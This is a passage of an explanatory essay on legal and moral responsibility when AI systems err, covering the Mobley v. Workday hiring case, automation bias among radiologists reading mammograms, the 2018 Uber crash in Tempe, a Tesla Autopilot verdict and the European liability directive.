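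In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software sold by Workday and that every employer rejected him. Workday argued that the employers made those decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. She was concerned that discrimination law would lose much of its force if software could reject applicants without the same legal consequences as a person. She has not decided whether the software discriminated. But if her reasoning stands, a developer cannot avoid responsibility just because its customers had the final say.

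### What happens when a person signs off

Many institutions try to keep a human expert responsible by having one approve whatever an AI system recommends. This works only if the expert notices when the system is wrong.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was correct.

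| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the figures may not hold in practice, since the radiologists were not using a real product.

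A newer experiment avoided both problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers judge 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. But when the tool wrongly marked healthy breasts, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers seem to have dismissed many false alarms but assumed that unmarked breasts were healthy. The experiment included only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

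Radiologists can defer to the AI in this way and still get better results overall, as in the Swedish trial. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of the tumours. If radiologists catch 90% of those 90 with the marks, up from 80% without them, they catch nine more. If they catch only 39% of the other ten, down from 71%, they miss about three more. The hospital is right to use the system, but the radiologist's signature offers little protection to the women whose cancers the AI missed.

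The problem extends beyond mammograms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed bad advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

The threat of a lawsuit may make doctors defer more to AI. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who agrees with it, even if her judgment is equally good in both cases.

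Holding people accountable for their accuracy can help, though. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task wrongly deferred to it less often when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Dratsch told RSNA, a radiologists' society, that users who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to this bias.

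Hospitals can also use AI as an independent second reader, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes. The radiologist then judges the image before seeing the AI's answer, so her opinion is a real check, like that of a second fingerprint examiner who does not know what the first one decided. To test whether a sign-off works, a hospital could plant wrong AI suggestions among old cases with known outcomes and count how many the radiologists correct.

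### Blaming the nearest person

If the person who signs off cannot catch the system's mistakes, their main function may be to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several accidents involving automated systems and described how people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

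A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits much of this description. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee at the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed her, which people do badly, and had disabled emergency braking that did not depend on her attention.

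Courts can divide responsibility between the person and the company. In August 2025 a Florida jury held a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash. The driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

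The new European directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes an injured person because a human operator contributed to the harm, as when a defective AI system and a radiologist's mistake together injure a patient. But the rule does not protect the radiologist, who may still face a negligence claim for approving an error she had little chance of noticing.
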